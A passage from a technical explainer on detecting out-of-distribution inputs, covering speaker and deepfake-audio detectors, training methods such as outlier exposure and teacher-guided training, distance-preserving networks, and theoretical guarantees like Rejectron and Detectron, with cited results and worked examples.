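| Adapted to CN-Celeb | Ordinary | not reported | 12.47% | 0.538 |
| Adapted to CN-Celeb | Adjusted | not reported | 11.67% | 0.526 |

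Before adaptation, the adjusted score lowered the equal error rate on CN-Celeb but raised the detection cost. In two other versions, the detection cost reached 1.000, which is no better than rejecting everyone. The adjustment would have looked like a clear success if judged by the equal error rate alone.

The adaptation uses unlabeled recordings from the new source. It first computes the average and variance, in each dimension, of the uncertainties on the original training data. It then trains the model to produce uncertainties on the new recordings that would be likely under a distribution with that average and variance. Only the part of the network that estimates uncertainty changes, which preserves what the rest has learned about voices, and small changes worked best.

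With the adjusted score, adaptation lowered the detection cost from 0.624 to 0.526 but raised the equal error rate from 10.56% to 11.67%. That trade-off is probably good for a system that needs few false matches. However, the method makes new recordings look about as reliable as the old ones, even if they are worse. The choice of network mattered at least as much as adaptation. An ordinary ResNet-34 that didn't estimate uncertainty did better than the adapted model on both measures, with an equal error rate of 11.09% and a detection cost of 0.488.

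Confidence can remain useful even when it is badly calibrated. In *On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models*, Plaquet and Bredin (2024) studied a model that works out who spoke when, without naming anyone. Its calibration error was at most 4.3 points on familiar kinds of recording but above 4.3 on 7 of 11 unfamiliar kinds. They examined four of these more closely, including the two with the worst calibration, and found that the parts where the model was least confident still had more errors than average.

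### Synthetic and converted voices

The strangers discussed so far matched an enrolled person by accident. People can also imitate a particular enrolled person deliberately, using synthetic speech, which a program generates from text, or voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording but keeps the words. The list-size formula is of little use for estimating this risk, because the imitator chooses the target.

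Speaker identification is poorly suited to catching a good imitation because its score measures how much a recording resembles an enrolled voice. A deepfake detector is a separate classifier that decides whether speech is genuine or artificial, whoever the speaker seems to be. A system may need both because speaker identification should reject a stranger whose natural speech passes the detector, and the detector may reject an imitation that passes speaker identification.

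Deepfake detectors can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a strong detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark of genuine and artificial speech. Its equal error rate was 0.21% on that benchmark and 11.2% on another collection, In-the-Wild. But with the threshold from the original benchmark, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. The 11.2% rate makes the detector look weaker but usable because it assumes a threshold chosen with the correct labels for the new data, which engineers don't have when a system is in use.

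Most of this failure came from the threshold. The scores still separated genuine from fake speech fairly well, but those for genuine recordings had shifted below the old threshold. The benchmarks for open-set speaker identification described above also set thresholds using labelled test scores, so they wouldn't reveal this kind of failure either.

Zhou and Wang then tried seven corrections that need no labels. They proved that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the equal error rate unchanged, though it can help by moving scores relative to the threshold. One such method assumes that the highest-scoring quarter of recordings are genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter are fake, then fits a new threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, this reduced the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%, while the share of fakes accepted rose only to 1.5%.

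On part of the ASVspoof 2021 benchmark, the same method accepted every fake. About 96% of those recordings were fake, so even the highest-scoring quarter was mostly fakes. None of the seven corrections improved the threshold on both collections. An engineer would need at least a rough idea of how common fakes are before relying on the quarter-based method, and a labelled sample from the new source would be safer.

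### Do deepfake detectors rely on who is speaking?

A deepfake detector might learn to associate certain voices with genuine speech instead of detecting signs of synthesis. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, suggest this as one reason detectors do badly on new data. They tested two detectors on the 2019 ASVspoof benchmark and on the 2021 version, which added telephone and compression effects. The equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 17.39% for AASIST and from 4.11% to 12.41% for RawNet2.

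They propose an identity sensitivity score to flag unreliable answers. The score takes the detector's log-odds that a recording is fake and separately adds five times the recording's similarity to each of ten reference speakers. It then converts the ten results back to probabilities and measures their interquartile range. This range ranked AASIST's errors above its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.954 on the 2019 data and 0.843 on the 2021 data. Ranking answers by how close the original probability was to 50% gave 0.936 and 0.813.

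The improvement is useful but small. The score is weaker evidence about identity than its name suggests, because it is computed without running the detector on a changed recording and depends heavily on how close the original probability is to 50%. If the reference speakers shift the log-odds by amounts between 0 and 0.5, a probability of 50% can rise to 62%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.6%. The recording that starts at 50% therefore gets a much higher sensitivity score, even if the detector doesn't use identity at all.

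To test the score more directly, Dar and Ross used voice conversion on 500 genuine recordings for each detector, half with high sensitivity and half with low. AASIST's probability changed by an average of 0.107 in the high group and 0.006 in the low group. This fits their explanation, but conversion also makes the recording artificial, so a good detector's output should change anyway. The tiny change in the low group is worrying because AASIST had classified those recordings as genuine before conversion, and its probability hardly changed afterward.

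Dar and Ross say the results are consistent with reliance on identity but don't prove it. A better test would use the same software to convert recordings to different voices, and measure changes in log-odds so that recordings scored near 50% don't automatically show larger effects. Training detectors on data in which voice and label are unrelated would show whether removing the shortcut lowers errors on new recordings.

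## Which changes to training reduce these failures?

If a classifier's features no longer show that an input is unfamiliar, a new score can't help, but a change to training might preserve that information. Recalibration doesn't preserve it because recalibration leaves the features unchanged. Training on more subtypes does, but only for the kinds of variety that engineers think to collect. Other methods try to preserve information more generally, and they differ in what information they make the features keep.

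### Copying what a broader network notices

Training a network to sort colon slides by tissue type does little to make it keep information that doesn't separate those types. Teacher-guided training, which Yang and colleagues propose in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, encourages it to keep some of that information. The classifier (the student) must predict some of what another network (the teacher) computes from the same image. The teacher is a frozen DINOv2, whose features separate out-of-domain images from valid ones almost perfectly.

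Part of the teacher's output reflects the tissue type, which the student already learns from the labels, so the method removes that part first. It averages the teacher's features for each class and finds the directions in which these averages differ. It then subtracts the overall average from each image's features and removes whatever lies in those directions. What remains is the residual, r. During training, a small extra network g predicts r from the student's features z, and the loss is

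L = classification loss + λ (1 − cos(g(z), r)),

where cos is the cosine similarity and λ is 1 in the main experiments.

For example, suppose the teacher has three features and the averages of two equally common classes are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). An image with teacher features (1.8, 0.3, 0.4) has the residual (0, 0.3, 0.4). If g predicts (0, 0.5, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the second term adds 0.4 to the loss. The student can reduce this term only if its features also carry information about the teacher's third feature.

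After training, engineers discard the teacher and the extra network, so the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one. The method needs no out-of-distribution examples.

It isn't obvious why this should help with other domains, since the student is trained only on its own. Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all colon slides share, so the residuals describe only differences among slides. Presumably it helps because some properties that vary a little among slides, such as texture, vary a lot between slides and street scenes.

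Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight single-domain datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and garbage. They used the same kinds of in-domain and out-of-domain test as in their earlier benchmark. The table gives average FPR@95 for a ResNet-50, which is again the share of valid inputs wrongly flagged. (The paper's text gives slightly different gains for the nearest-neighbour and energy scores.)

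| Score | Out-of-domain, ordinary → teacher-guided | In-domain, ordinary → teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 35.0% → 22.7% | 70.3% → 68.4% |
| MSP | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |
| Energy score | 52.7% → 41.7% | 73.9% → 67.5% |

The features also varied in more directions on seven of the eight datasets. For colon tissue, the effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1.

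Average accuracy on valid images rose from 83.8% to 85.2%. The largest gains were on rocks (66.5% to 74.2%) and food (52.9% to 57.8%), while accuracy on yoga poses fell from 84.8% to 80.7%. Each figure is the best of three training runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real change.

Teacher-guided training can't give the student an ability the teacher lacks. DINOv2 is poor at detecting unseen classes from the same domain, and so was the student after this training. Engineers with enough compute to run DINOv2 alongside the classifier, as in the domain filter described earlier, will probably catch more out-of-domain inputs than the student would alone.

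Choosing λ may also be difficult. On satellite images, the out-of-domain FPR@95 of MSP was 20.7%, 11.4%, 23.8% and 14.5% at λ values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Engineers with no OOD examples couldn't have known which value was best. With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR@95 stayed below 5% at all four values, compared with 13.7% after ordinary training.

When the student was also a DINOv2, its Mahalanobis result barely improved, from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student gains little from a teacher so similar to it.

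Another training method, supervised contrastive learning, pulls images of the same class together in feature space. It did worse than ordinary training on out-of-domain inputs, with a Mahalanobis figure of 32.0%. We would expect this if tightly grouped classes leave too little room for other information.

### Training on unfamiliar examples

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data and teaches the classifier to be uncertain about them. For valid images x with labels y and outliers x′, the loss is

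L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, α is a weight and u gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a network that gives an outlier 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15 on that image. The lowest possible loss is 2.30, which it reaches by giving each class 10%.

To give uncertain predictions on outliers, the network must represent the features that distinguish them from valid images. If the outliers for the toy cat-versus-truck network included dogs, muzzle shape would become a useful feature.

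Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using outliers from a collection called TIN-597. It improved detection on five of six collections with unseen classes. The exception was MNIST, probably because its handwritten digits look so different from the photographs in the other collections.

The improvement came with lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and an accuracy drop of more than 10% under covariate shift. The shifted images included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of the same classes from two other collections. A likely reason is that the network learned to be uncertain about many images that differ from its training data, such as a blurry aeroplane. A test of detection alone would not reveal this loss of accuracy. The experiment covers one architecture and one set of outliers, so the loss could be smaller with others.

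A classifier trained with outlier exposure can signal an unfamiliar input only by being uncertain among the known classes. It may be just as uncertain about a valid photograph of a keyboard beside a mouse. Adding a "none of these" class removes this ambiguity, because softmax can then assign probability to the input belonging to no known class.

The hard part of adding a "none of these" class is choosing its examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", then tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

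Two kinds of outlier are very few to train on, and a broader collection would probably work better. The Voyager detector benefited considerably from varied web photographs. Even with a broad collection, the network's output is still a guess for anything unlike its training examples. Adding a class for outliers is most promising when engineers can predict what will go wrong, such as blank slides in a microscope scanner. It is less promising for self-driving cars, an example Li and colleagues mention, because the unfamiliar things on the road are different each time.

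### Larger models and broader pretraining

Pretraining on a large, varied collection makes a network keep many kinds of detail, and nobody has to choose outliers. A network that learned to distinguish dogs from cats during pretraining may still do so after it is trained to classify cats and trucks.

Li and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, using ImageNet as the valid data. The table shows FPR@95 for MSP. FPR@95 has its usual meaning here, the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of valid images are accepted. The DINOv2 network, ViT-G/14, is far larger than the other two and was trained on internet-scale data.

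| Network | Unseen objects (ImageNet-OOD) | Textures | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) | 56.2% | 48.0% | 44.8% |

The largest network did much better but still accepted about half of the out-of-distribution images. Other logit-based scores reduced its acceptance rate for unseen objects to 45–47%.

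Some of the remaining error seems to come from indistinguishable features. The linear probe described earlier still had over 5% error on this network, and Li and colleagues found that the error shrank very slowly as networks grew.

A network's pretraining data can matter more than its accuracy. Across 54 networks, detection by MSP generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but the relationship was much weaker above about 75%. Some networks did far better than others of similar accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so they had already learned about the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar. This helps if the same classes appear in use, but the test results overstate how well the networks would detect something new to them.

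Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can undo much of the benefit of pretraining. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on single-domain data, its out-of-domain FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance rose from 1.1% to 22.3%.

The calculation behind each training step helps to explain the loss. Let W hold the last layer's weights, with one row per class. Let p be the predicted probabilities, and let y have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to the features is

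Wᵀ(p − y).

The entries of p − y add up to zero, so with six classes the gradient lies in a space of at most five dimensions. The DINOv2 network in these experiments has 384 features, which leaves at least 379 directions in which the labels have no direct effect at that step. Weight decay can shrink the network's response in those directions, and updates to earlier layers can change it. Data augmentation that randomly changes the colours of training images can add to the damage by training the network to ignore colour.

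Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new last layer avoids this because the features don't change. The classifier may then be less accurate on the narrow task. But Yang and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which full fine-tuning was up to 7% less accurate than this method on out-of-distribution benchmarks, even when it was more accurate on valid data.

### Preserving the distances between inputs

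Two designs from 2020 were meant to keep different inputs from ending up with the same features, without using a teacher model or outlier examples. One of them, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), learns a central point for each class and bases its confidence on how close an input's features are to that point. An input far from every point gets low confidence for all classes. A penalty during training discourages the network from responding too little or too much to changes in the input.

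The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the correction never changes by more than c times as much as the input does, where c is less than 1. Then, for any two inputs x and x′,

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

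If c is 0.5, two inputs that are 10 units apart are between 5 and 15 units apart after one block. They can't become identical, but after ten blocks the lower limit on their distance is only about 0.01, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network. Actual distances may shrink much less than the limit allows.

SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, this layer gives each logit a variance as well as a value, and a high variance lowers the confidence.

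This should help with inputs that are far from all the training data. It is less suited to unseen classes, because the distance between images is a poor guide to what they show. An image of a dog may be closer to an image of a cat in the same pose than that cat image is to an image of another cat.

The same review describes SNGP as matching the OOD detection of a deep ensemble while using little more computing resources than one network. A newer benchmark does not support this. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods in *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for a few of them, including DDU, a later distance-preserving method that measures how common an input's features are among those of valid inputs.

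| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four tests, and DUQ did worse in both of its tests. DDU did better in three tests but much worse on near-OOD images with ImageNet.

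The benchmark may be unfair to SNGP. The ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the limit on stretching was applied only after pretraining. In another test, on handwritten letters, SNGP averaged below 30% accuracy, while an ordinary network reached at least 93%. Such a large gap suggests that the settings were poorly suited to SNGP. The results are better evidence that the method is hard to use than that its principle is wrong.

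*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) evaluated SNGP using images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques. On images from other datasets, SNGP was less overconfident than an ordinary network or one that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a number, rather than a class, from eleven chemical measurements of white wines, then tested them on red wines. SNGP's uncertainty separated red wines from white with an AUROC of 0.976, about as well as the Mahalanobis distance computed on the measurements themselves (0.982).

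The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, close to guessing. The best uncertainty method, an ensemble of networks, reached only 0.666. A classifier trained to tell the two colours apart still reached 0.954, so the measurements contained plenty of evidence of colour. The selected red wines were unusual in their combination of values, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity, rather than in their distance from the training data.

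In a version of the test where Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the correct uncertainty, the correct value was typically 36% higher for the selected red wines than for the white ones, while SNGP's estimate was 15% lower. This was one small test, with about 134 wines of each colour, but it shows how a method can preserve distances and still miss an unusual input.

### Ignoring a change or noticing it

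Engineers design networks to be invariant to harmless changes and use data augmentation to increase that invariance. Li and colleagues point out that this invariance conflicts with using the same predictions to detect covariate shift. If a classifier correctly labels a painted cat with the same probabilities it gives a photographed one, those probabilities can't be used to detect the change from photographs to paintings.

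Methods that raise accuracy don't always improve detection. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes an earlier study of 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained further accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images.

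The conflict is less severe if the answer and the detector can use different information. Suppose the toy network had a second feature, "brushstrokes", that was near 0 for photographs and 1 for paintings, and its last layer gave this feature no weight. A painted cat with a fur value of 0.9 would still get the answer "cat" with 98.2% confidence, but a distance score could flag it. Teacher-guided training may work partly this way, which would explain how it improved detection without lowering average accuracy. Its accuracy tests covered only valid images, so they don't show how well the classifier handles harmless changes.

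*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* uses a separate set of features for each of the two jobs, although its second job is learning new classes rather than ignoring harmless changes. It separates them because more collapsed features were better for detection but worse for learning new classes. In the first set, which is for learning new classes, a penalty keeps images apart by adding −ln d for each image, where d is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training batch. A distance of 0.1 adds 2.3 and a distance of 1 adds nothing. A later stage with fixed weights then gathers each class tightly for classification and detection.

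Clustering each class's features tightly doesn't help detection in every network, so the best training method probably depends on how varied the valid data are, and the best detection score depends on the training method. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tries to predict which scores will suit a network from eight measurements of how collapsed its features are, without any out-of-distribution (OOD) data for that network. A predictor trained on one architecture produced shortlists of scores for another. On average, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score overall was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single choice. An engineer would still have to pick from the shortlist, which is hard to do well without OOD examples.

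## Can any method guarantee that such inputs are caught?

No detector can be guaranteed to catch every kind of out-of-distribution input, even with a perfect description of the valid ones. A weaker guarantee is possible if the detector can also examine a batch of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used. This guarantee requires strong assumptions, and it limits wrong answers but does not ensure that every unfamiliar input is flagged.

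### A perfect model of valid data

Suppose each input is a single number. Valid inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). An obvious detector computes the exact density of valid data at x, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and flags inputs with low density. This ranks inputs by their distance from 0.

The AUROC is the probability that the detector correctly ranks a random valid input X and a random OOD input Y. The ranking is correct if |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855.

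Ranking inputs by x itself does better, because Y exceeds X with probability 0.921. But if the OOD inputs follow N(−2, 1) instead, the same ranking is nearly always wrong.

| Score | AUROC, OOD data N(2, 1) | AUROC, OOD data N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low density under N(0, 1) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| High x | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| Low x | 0.079 | 0.921 |

The best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the OOD density divided by the valid density. For N(2, 1) the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so ranking inputs by x is optimal and no score can beat 0.921. An engineer who knows only the valid data can't compute this ratio.

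Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a more general result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If a score gives the same value to inputs that differ, as practically every score does, it does no better than guessing on some OOD distribution. One of their examples starts from a two-dimensional bell curve and moves every point onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The density depends only on that distance, so each point has the same density under the bell curve as it had before the move. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though the line is obvious in a plot.

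An inaccurate density model can detect invalid inputs better than the true density does. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image generator as the true source of valid data, so they knew the exact density of every image. They then trained a second, less accurate model on 40,000 images from that generator. The true density separated valid images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96, while the second model reached 0.98.

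### Why generative models fail

Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, also compute a likelihood (a probability or density) for any input. Using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. For one family of models, it found that this would happen whatever the parameter values.

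Some researchers concluded that images of house numbers really have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, but never turn up there because they occupy a tiny volume. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence that occurs has roughly 75 heads. On this view, a detector should flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood.

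Zhang and colleagues think that errors in the models are a more likely explanation, and they show how small such errors can be. Suppose there are a million equally likely valid pictures and 10,000 OOD ones. A perfect model gives each valid picture a probability of one in a million and each OOD picture zero. A slightly wrong model shifts 1% of the total probability to the OOD pictures. Each of them then gets 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each valid picture drops to 0.99 in a million. Every OOD picture now has a higher probability than every valid one, so the AUROC is 0, yet 99% of the pictures the model generates would be valid.

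Their explanation assumes that house numbers are impossible under the CIFAR-10 distribution. That assumption is plausible, but as they acknowledge, nobody can test it. The explanation would also account for why flagging unusually high likelihoods often works, since doing so corrects for a known error in the models.

Another problem that better training would not solve is that densities depend on how we represent the data, as *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out. Under N(0, 1), the density is about 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.05 at x = 2. If we stretch the scale tenfold around 0 and leave it alone around 2, the densities become 0.04 and 0.05, and their order reverses. The stretching loses no information, because we can undo it. The likelihood ratio between two distributions doesn't have this problem, since stretching divides both of their densities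 at a given point by the same factor. A density of exactly zero also stays zero, so a perfect model would still catch inputs that are impossible under the valid distribution.

Li and colleagues likewise conclude that generative models have fundamental limits of their own.

### When valid examples are enough

Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from valid data alone is possible if we assume enough about how they differ from valid inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems but notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions are sufficient.

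Detection is learnable if, with enough valid examples, an algorithm can bring its error as close as we like to the lowest possible error. In the stronger, uniform version, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution that the assumptions allow.

| Assumption about valid and OOD inputs | Learnable? | With a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | Not in general | No |
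| A gap wider than a known distance separates the regions | Yes | Yes, if the valid region has a limited size |
| The regions are separate, and valid or OOD data have a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the valid region has a limited size |
| The regions are separate, and valid data have a density on a convex region | Yes | No |

Even if valid and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs occupy separate regions, a method may not be able to tell them apart, because the regions can interlock at arbitrarily small scales. If the valid examples are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, then 0.6 might be valid or might belong to an OOD region that begins just beyond 0.5. More examples narrow the gaps between them but don't show whether the inputs in those gaps are valid.

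A method can guarantee this if the minimum distance between valid and OOD inputs is known. For example, if OOD inputs are always more than 0.1 away from valid ones, any input within 0.1 of a training example must be valid. A nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of 0.1 accepts those inputs and rejects all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer valid ones as training examples are added.

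The number of examples needed may be enormous, though. Covering a line of length 1 takes 10 pieces of length 0.1, but filling a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes 10²⁰ cubes with sides of 0.1. Real images probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be one reason detectors work as well as they do. The gap must also exist in whatever space the detector uses. There is no gap in the toy cat-versus-truck network's feature space, because the distance between the dog and a cat is zero.

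### Guaranteeing correct answers

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids the impossibility by changing both the goal and the available data. Its learner may accept an unfamiliar input as long as it labels the input correctly, and it receives unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

They call this PQ learning, after the distribution P of the training inputs and the distribution Q of the test inputs. Let f be the rule that gives the correct label, either positive or negative. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. The goal is

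Pr_P(x ∉ S) + Pr_Q(x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

with high probability. The first term is the share of valid inputs that the learner rejects, and the second is the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong.

The definition sets no fixed limit on the share of test inputs the learner rejects, because sometimes it should reject nearly all of them. But that share can exceed the rejection rate on valid inputs by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the distance is 0.3 and the learner rejects 1% of valid inputs, it rejects at most 31% of test inputs.

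The error rate is measured over all test inputs, including those the learner rejects. If the learner rejects 95% of test inputs, labels 3% correctly and labels 2% wrongly, it meets an error target of 2%, but its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it labels, is 40%.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, needs a class of possible rules chosen in advance, such as all rules that draw a straight boundary. With n training inputs and n test inputs, it works as follows:

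1. Choose a classifier h from the class that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which their answers differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

An ordinary training procedure can carry out step 2. It gives each test input the opposite of h's label and repeats every training example n + 1 times, so that one mistake on a training input outweighs all the possible gains on test inputs.

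Rejectron's error guarantee holds because the correct rule f is in the class and agrees with every training label, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would disagree with h on every input that h got wrong, and Rejectron could not have stopped. The algorithm doesn't need to identify f. It never rejects a training input, so with enough training data it will rarely reject a new valid one. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

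The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of valid inputs and makes errors on at most 2ε* of test inputs, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. A class of single intervals on a line has d = 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

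For single intervals and δ = 0.05, Rejectron is guaranteed to have at most 13% rejections and 26% errors with 10,000 inputs of each kind. With a million of each, the limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so the limits would exceed 100% for most real training sets. Rejectron may do much better than its guarantee, but no algorithm can have a much better guarantee for every class. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm, the error plus rejections can be at least proportional to √(d/n), so halving this bound takes about four times as much data.

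The theorem assumes that the class contains f, that f is the same in training and use, and that the training labels have no errors. It also assumes that the training procedure always finds the best-fitting classifier in the class. But it makes no assumption about how P and Q are related. A second version allows an adversary to choose the test inputs after seeing h.

### An example with intervals

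Suppose the positive training inputs lie between 3 and 5, and the negative ones lie between 0 and 2 or between 6 and 10. Of 100 test inputs, 70 fall within these ranges and 30 cluster at 20. Rejectron's classifier h labels everything from 2.5 to 5.5 positive and everything else negative, and ε is 0.05.

If the correct rule labels one interval positive, that interval must contain 3 to 5 and end before 6. Every rule that fits the training data therefore labels 20 negative, so Rejectron accepts the cluster and labels it correctly. A nearest-neighbour detector would probably reject the cluster because it is far from the training data.

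If the correct rule may have two intervals, the second could run from 15 to 25 without contradicting any training label. A rule with that second interval disagrees with h on 30% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects the cluster.

Rejectron needs further rounds when one alternative can't cover every doubtful region. Suppose there were also a test cluster at 40 and negative training inputs at 30. A single extra interval couldn't include both clusters without also including the negative inputs at 30, so Rejectron would reject one cluster in the first round and the other in the second.

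The inputs and their distances from the training data are the same whether the rule has one interval or two, so an answer's safety depends on what is assumed about the rule.

### An experiment with repeated mistakes

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then built two test sets. The first was half ordinary lower-case letters and half capitals. The second replaced the capitals with thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that the classifier had got wrong.

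The comparison method, SelectiveNet, is a network trained to decline some inputs without seeing the test set. It rejected 21% of ordinary letters and 46% of the set with capitals, where it made few errors. It rejected only 24% of the set with repeated mistakes. Each copy in that set looked like an ordinary letter, so only the repetition could distinguish it.

The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then rejected the inputs that looked most like test inputs. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and few unnecessary rejections on both sets. This is encouraging, but the task was easy, and the method lacks Rejectron's guarantee.

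### Testing a small batch

Rejectron is hard to use with real neural networks. It handles only two classes and has no protection against overfitting. With 50,000 training examples, step 2 would also require about 2.5 billion copies. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns the idea into a practical test called Detectron, which raises an alarm about a whole batch of inputs.

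Detectron trains a new classifier to label the training data correctly while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the batch. It gives each input in a batch of m a weight of 1/(m + 1) instead of copying training examples, so a batch of 20 has a total weight of 20/21, slightly less than one training example. It then trains more classifiers, up to five in total, each to disagree with the deployed classifier on the inputs where no earlier one did.

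A flexible network can learn to disagree on some valid inputs too, so Detectron needs a baseline. It repeats the procedure on 100 batches of valid inputs, each the same size as the new batch, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than on 95% of them. A variant measures how uncertain the classifiers' average prediction is.

This design can ignore harmless shifts. If every classifier that fits the photographs also labels painted cats as cats, it should be difficult to train a new one to disagree with the original on the paintings, so the design should not raise an alarm.

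Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that lowered accuracy: a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart-disease records from other health systems. The table gives the share of shifted batches that the uncertainty variant detected, followed by the best result among seven other methods at that batch size.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
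|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 35%, other 33% | 56%, other 52% | 92%, other 74% |
| Tissue from other hospitals | 97%, other 42% | 100%, other 62% | 100%, other 89% |
| Heart-disease records | 45%, other 15% | 88%, other 51% | 100%, other 98% |

The results for tissue and heart disease are impressive, especially for small batches. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the advantage with 10 or 20 inputs is within the margin of error. All the methods had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a hospital that tested one batch a day would get about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed.

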